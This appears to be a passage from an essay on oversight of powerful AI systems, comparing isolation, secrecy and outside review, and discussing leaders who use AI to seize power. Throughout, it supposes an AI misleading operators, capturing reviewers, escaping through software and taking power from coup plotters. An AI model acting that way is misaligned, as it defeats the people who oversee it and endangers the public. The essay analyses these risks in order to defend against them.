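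Legal protection for whistleblowers has a gap too. US law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to demonstrate when experts disagree about what an AI system might do and when. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would lower the chance of a catastrophe. That would encourage more people to come forward, but someone outside the small group would still need to be able to receive their reports and act on them.

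### Isolation without secrecy

Isolation doesn't require secrecy. A government could keep an AI system behind an air gap and still publish its test results, the safety case and the reasons for each decision. The AI Futures Project argues against secrecy, and most of its argument would also apply to a connected system.

The table compares the four combinations. The numbers of people are rough, and assume a small staff inside and a large research community outside.

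| Arrangement | Channels | People who can catch an error | Main route to takeover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated and secret | Operators and whatever they carry out | A few dozen at most | Leaders act on misleading output that no outsider has checked |
| Isolated but openly reviewed | Operators, and reviewers if they read what the system writes | The staff and up to thousands of reviewers | The system misleads operators in a way the published records don't reveal |
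| Connected and secret | Networks, tools, code and authorised users | Perhaps thousands of users, but only a few dozen who see the safety evidence | The system acts directly through other computers, and few people know to look for it |
| Connected and open | All of these and the public | Potentially millions of users and thousands of researchers | The system escapes through software or gains influence gradually through wide use |

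The connected and secret arrangement looks worst, since it combines many channels with few informed critics. A company's most capable unreleased model may be close to this arrangement. Isolation with open review looks best, provided that the review doesn't reopen too many channels. Choosing between the first and last rows is harder, because an isolated, secret system has far fewer ways out, but a flaw in a widely used system is more likely to be found before anyone gives the system control over something important.

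Openness helps a hostile government or a terrorist group learn what a system can do. AI Futures Project accepts this drawback but expects officials to exaggerate it, because a foreign intelligence service would already know much of the information and a published safety case does little to help anyone build a rival system. This argument is more convincing for a safety case than for a transcript in which the system designs a weapon.

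### Ten thousand reviewers

AI Futures Project's plan would let at least ten thousand outside researchers query every model a company still uses internally, which goes further than publishing documents. Employees could also criticise the safety case in public without the company's approval. The same small group would still make the decisions, but it would have to answer many more objections.

Suppose each person who can question the system has a 0.1% chance of finding a particular dangerous flaw. Thirty insiders would have about a 3% chance of finding it between them, whereas ten thousand outsiders would almost certainly find it. But if the system also had a 0.1% chance of capturing each outsider, it would capture ten on average.

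Those ten would have much less leverage than operators, and the company would monitor their conversations. They could still run code the system wrote, or publish a confident but mistaken defence of its safety. With a conventional product, thousands of critics would probably be worth this risk. The more basic problem for an isolated system is that outside researchers would need a network connection to question it. AI Futures Project wrote its proposal for company models, and applying it unchanged to an air-gapped one would end the isolation.

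Reviewers may not need to talk with the system. Forethought suggests that when a capability is too dangerous to share, the project should at least save logs and transcripts of its use and give them to several trusted parties. The proposal is meant to stop officials from misusing AI, but the same records could help reviewers look for misalignment.

An isolated facility could do this in stages. Outside researchers would propose tests, and staff would run them and send back the scores. Thousands of people could examine the scores, which the system could hardly use to send anyone a message. A smaller group of vetted reviewers could read full transcripts, and only operators could question the system directly.

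The system could still influence outside reviewers through a transcript, because it wrote part of the text and may have expected outsiders to read it. But the system can't see how a reviewer reacts and adjust its next answer, or build a relationship over months. The reviewers would also have no reason to consult it about anything else, so they would not come to depend on its advice.

Reviewers who only read records would learn less, because they can't immediately ask a follow-up question when they notice an odd answer. Suppose reading records is only a tenth as effective as questioning the system directly, so that each reviewer has a 0.01% chance of finding the flaw. Ten thousand reviewers would still have a 63% chance of finding it, compared with 3% for the insiders. These figures assume that the reviewers work independently. If there is a 20% chance that no current method can detect the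 flaw, the reviewers' chance falls to 51%, and recruiting more of them could never raise it above 80%.

The records also have to be accurate and complete. A false log could mislead thousands of reviewers at once, so a separate machine should do the recording. Officials may remove sensitive passages, either to protect real secrets or to avoid embarrassment. Forethought proposes giving independent auditors enough access to check that the shared information is accurate and the redactions are justified.

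Outside reviewers need to see the records early enough to influence the decision. If they receive them six months after a minister has approved a connection, they may only be able to explain what went wrong. The board could use its checkpoints to prevent this, by refusing to vote on a new permission until the reviewers had seen the records and had time to object. This would be difficult in an emergency, and a government that says it is in a race may treat every decision as an emergency.

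### Leaders who use an AI to seize power

The danger discussed so far is that a system uses leaders to pursue its own aims, but leaders can also misuse the system. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, which Davidson and Hadshar also co-wrote, describes how a head of state, an official or a company executive might use advanced AI to seize a country illegally. In this case the AI may be doing exactly what its user wants, so aligning it better with that user's wishes would make the coup easier.

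The report identifies three things that would raise the risk. Leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey them alone. Somebody could build systems that appear to serve the public but are secretly loyal to one person. A few people could also gain exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

Isolation affects these differently. The first two lead to a coup mainly when AI systems are at work throughout the army or government, and an isolated system isn't. It might still write the software for those systems, and Forethought warns that if one project supplies a whole government, a single hidden flaw or loyalty could be present everywhere. Exclusive access can lead to a coup without any such deployment. A leader could get legal strategies and weapon designs from an isolated system, and the rules that keep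 other people out would also keep them from getting the same help. Limiting the number of operators can therefore reduce one danger while increasing the other.

The two dangers can also occur in sequence. Forethought notes that people might stage a coup with a system they wrongly believe is loyal to them. The coup could succeed for a time, until the system took power from the plotters. By then the plotters would have removed the courts, officials or officers who might have stopped the system. An AI that could never have overcome those institutions itself would only have to outmanoeuvre the few people left in charge.

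When the same few people use the system, judge its safety and decide who may know about it, both dangers have the same source. A leader who hopes to gain power from the system has a motive to believe it is safe, dismiss a worried engineer and exclude outside reviewers. The two dangers may also leave similar evidence. If a transcript shows a president asking how to weaken the legislature and the system giving useful advice, a reviewer may not be able to tell which is using the other, but can raise the alarm without knowing.

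The remedies overlap only in part. Approval by several people and records that outsiders can read help against both dangers. But Forethought's preferred protection against a coup is to share powerful capabilities widely, including with legislators from different parties, auditors and foreign officials. This would add many human channels to an isolated system. Forethought's fallback, sharing only the records, fits isolation much better. The leader keeps the more powerful tool, but others can see how the leader uses it.

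This works only if the leader can't stop the records from reaching them. A president who could cancel the reviewers' access or dismiss the board could remove both protections when they mattered most. Forethought admits that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards while seizing power, but expects some would-be plotters to act only if it is easy. A law requiring that the records go automatically to all the major parties in the legislature would at least force such a leader to break it openly before gaining sole control.
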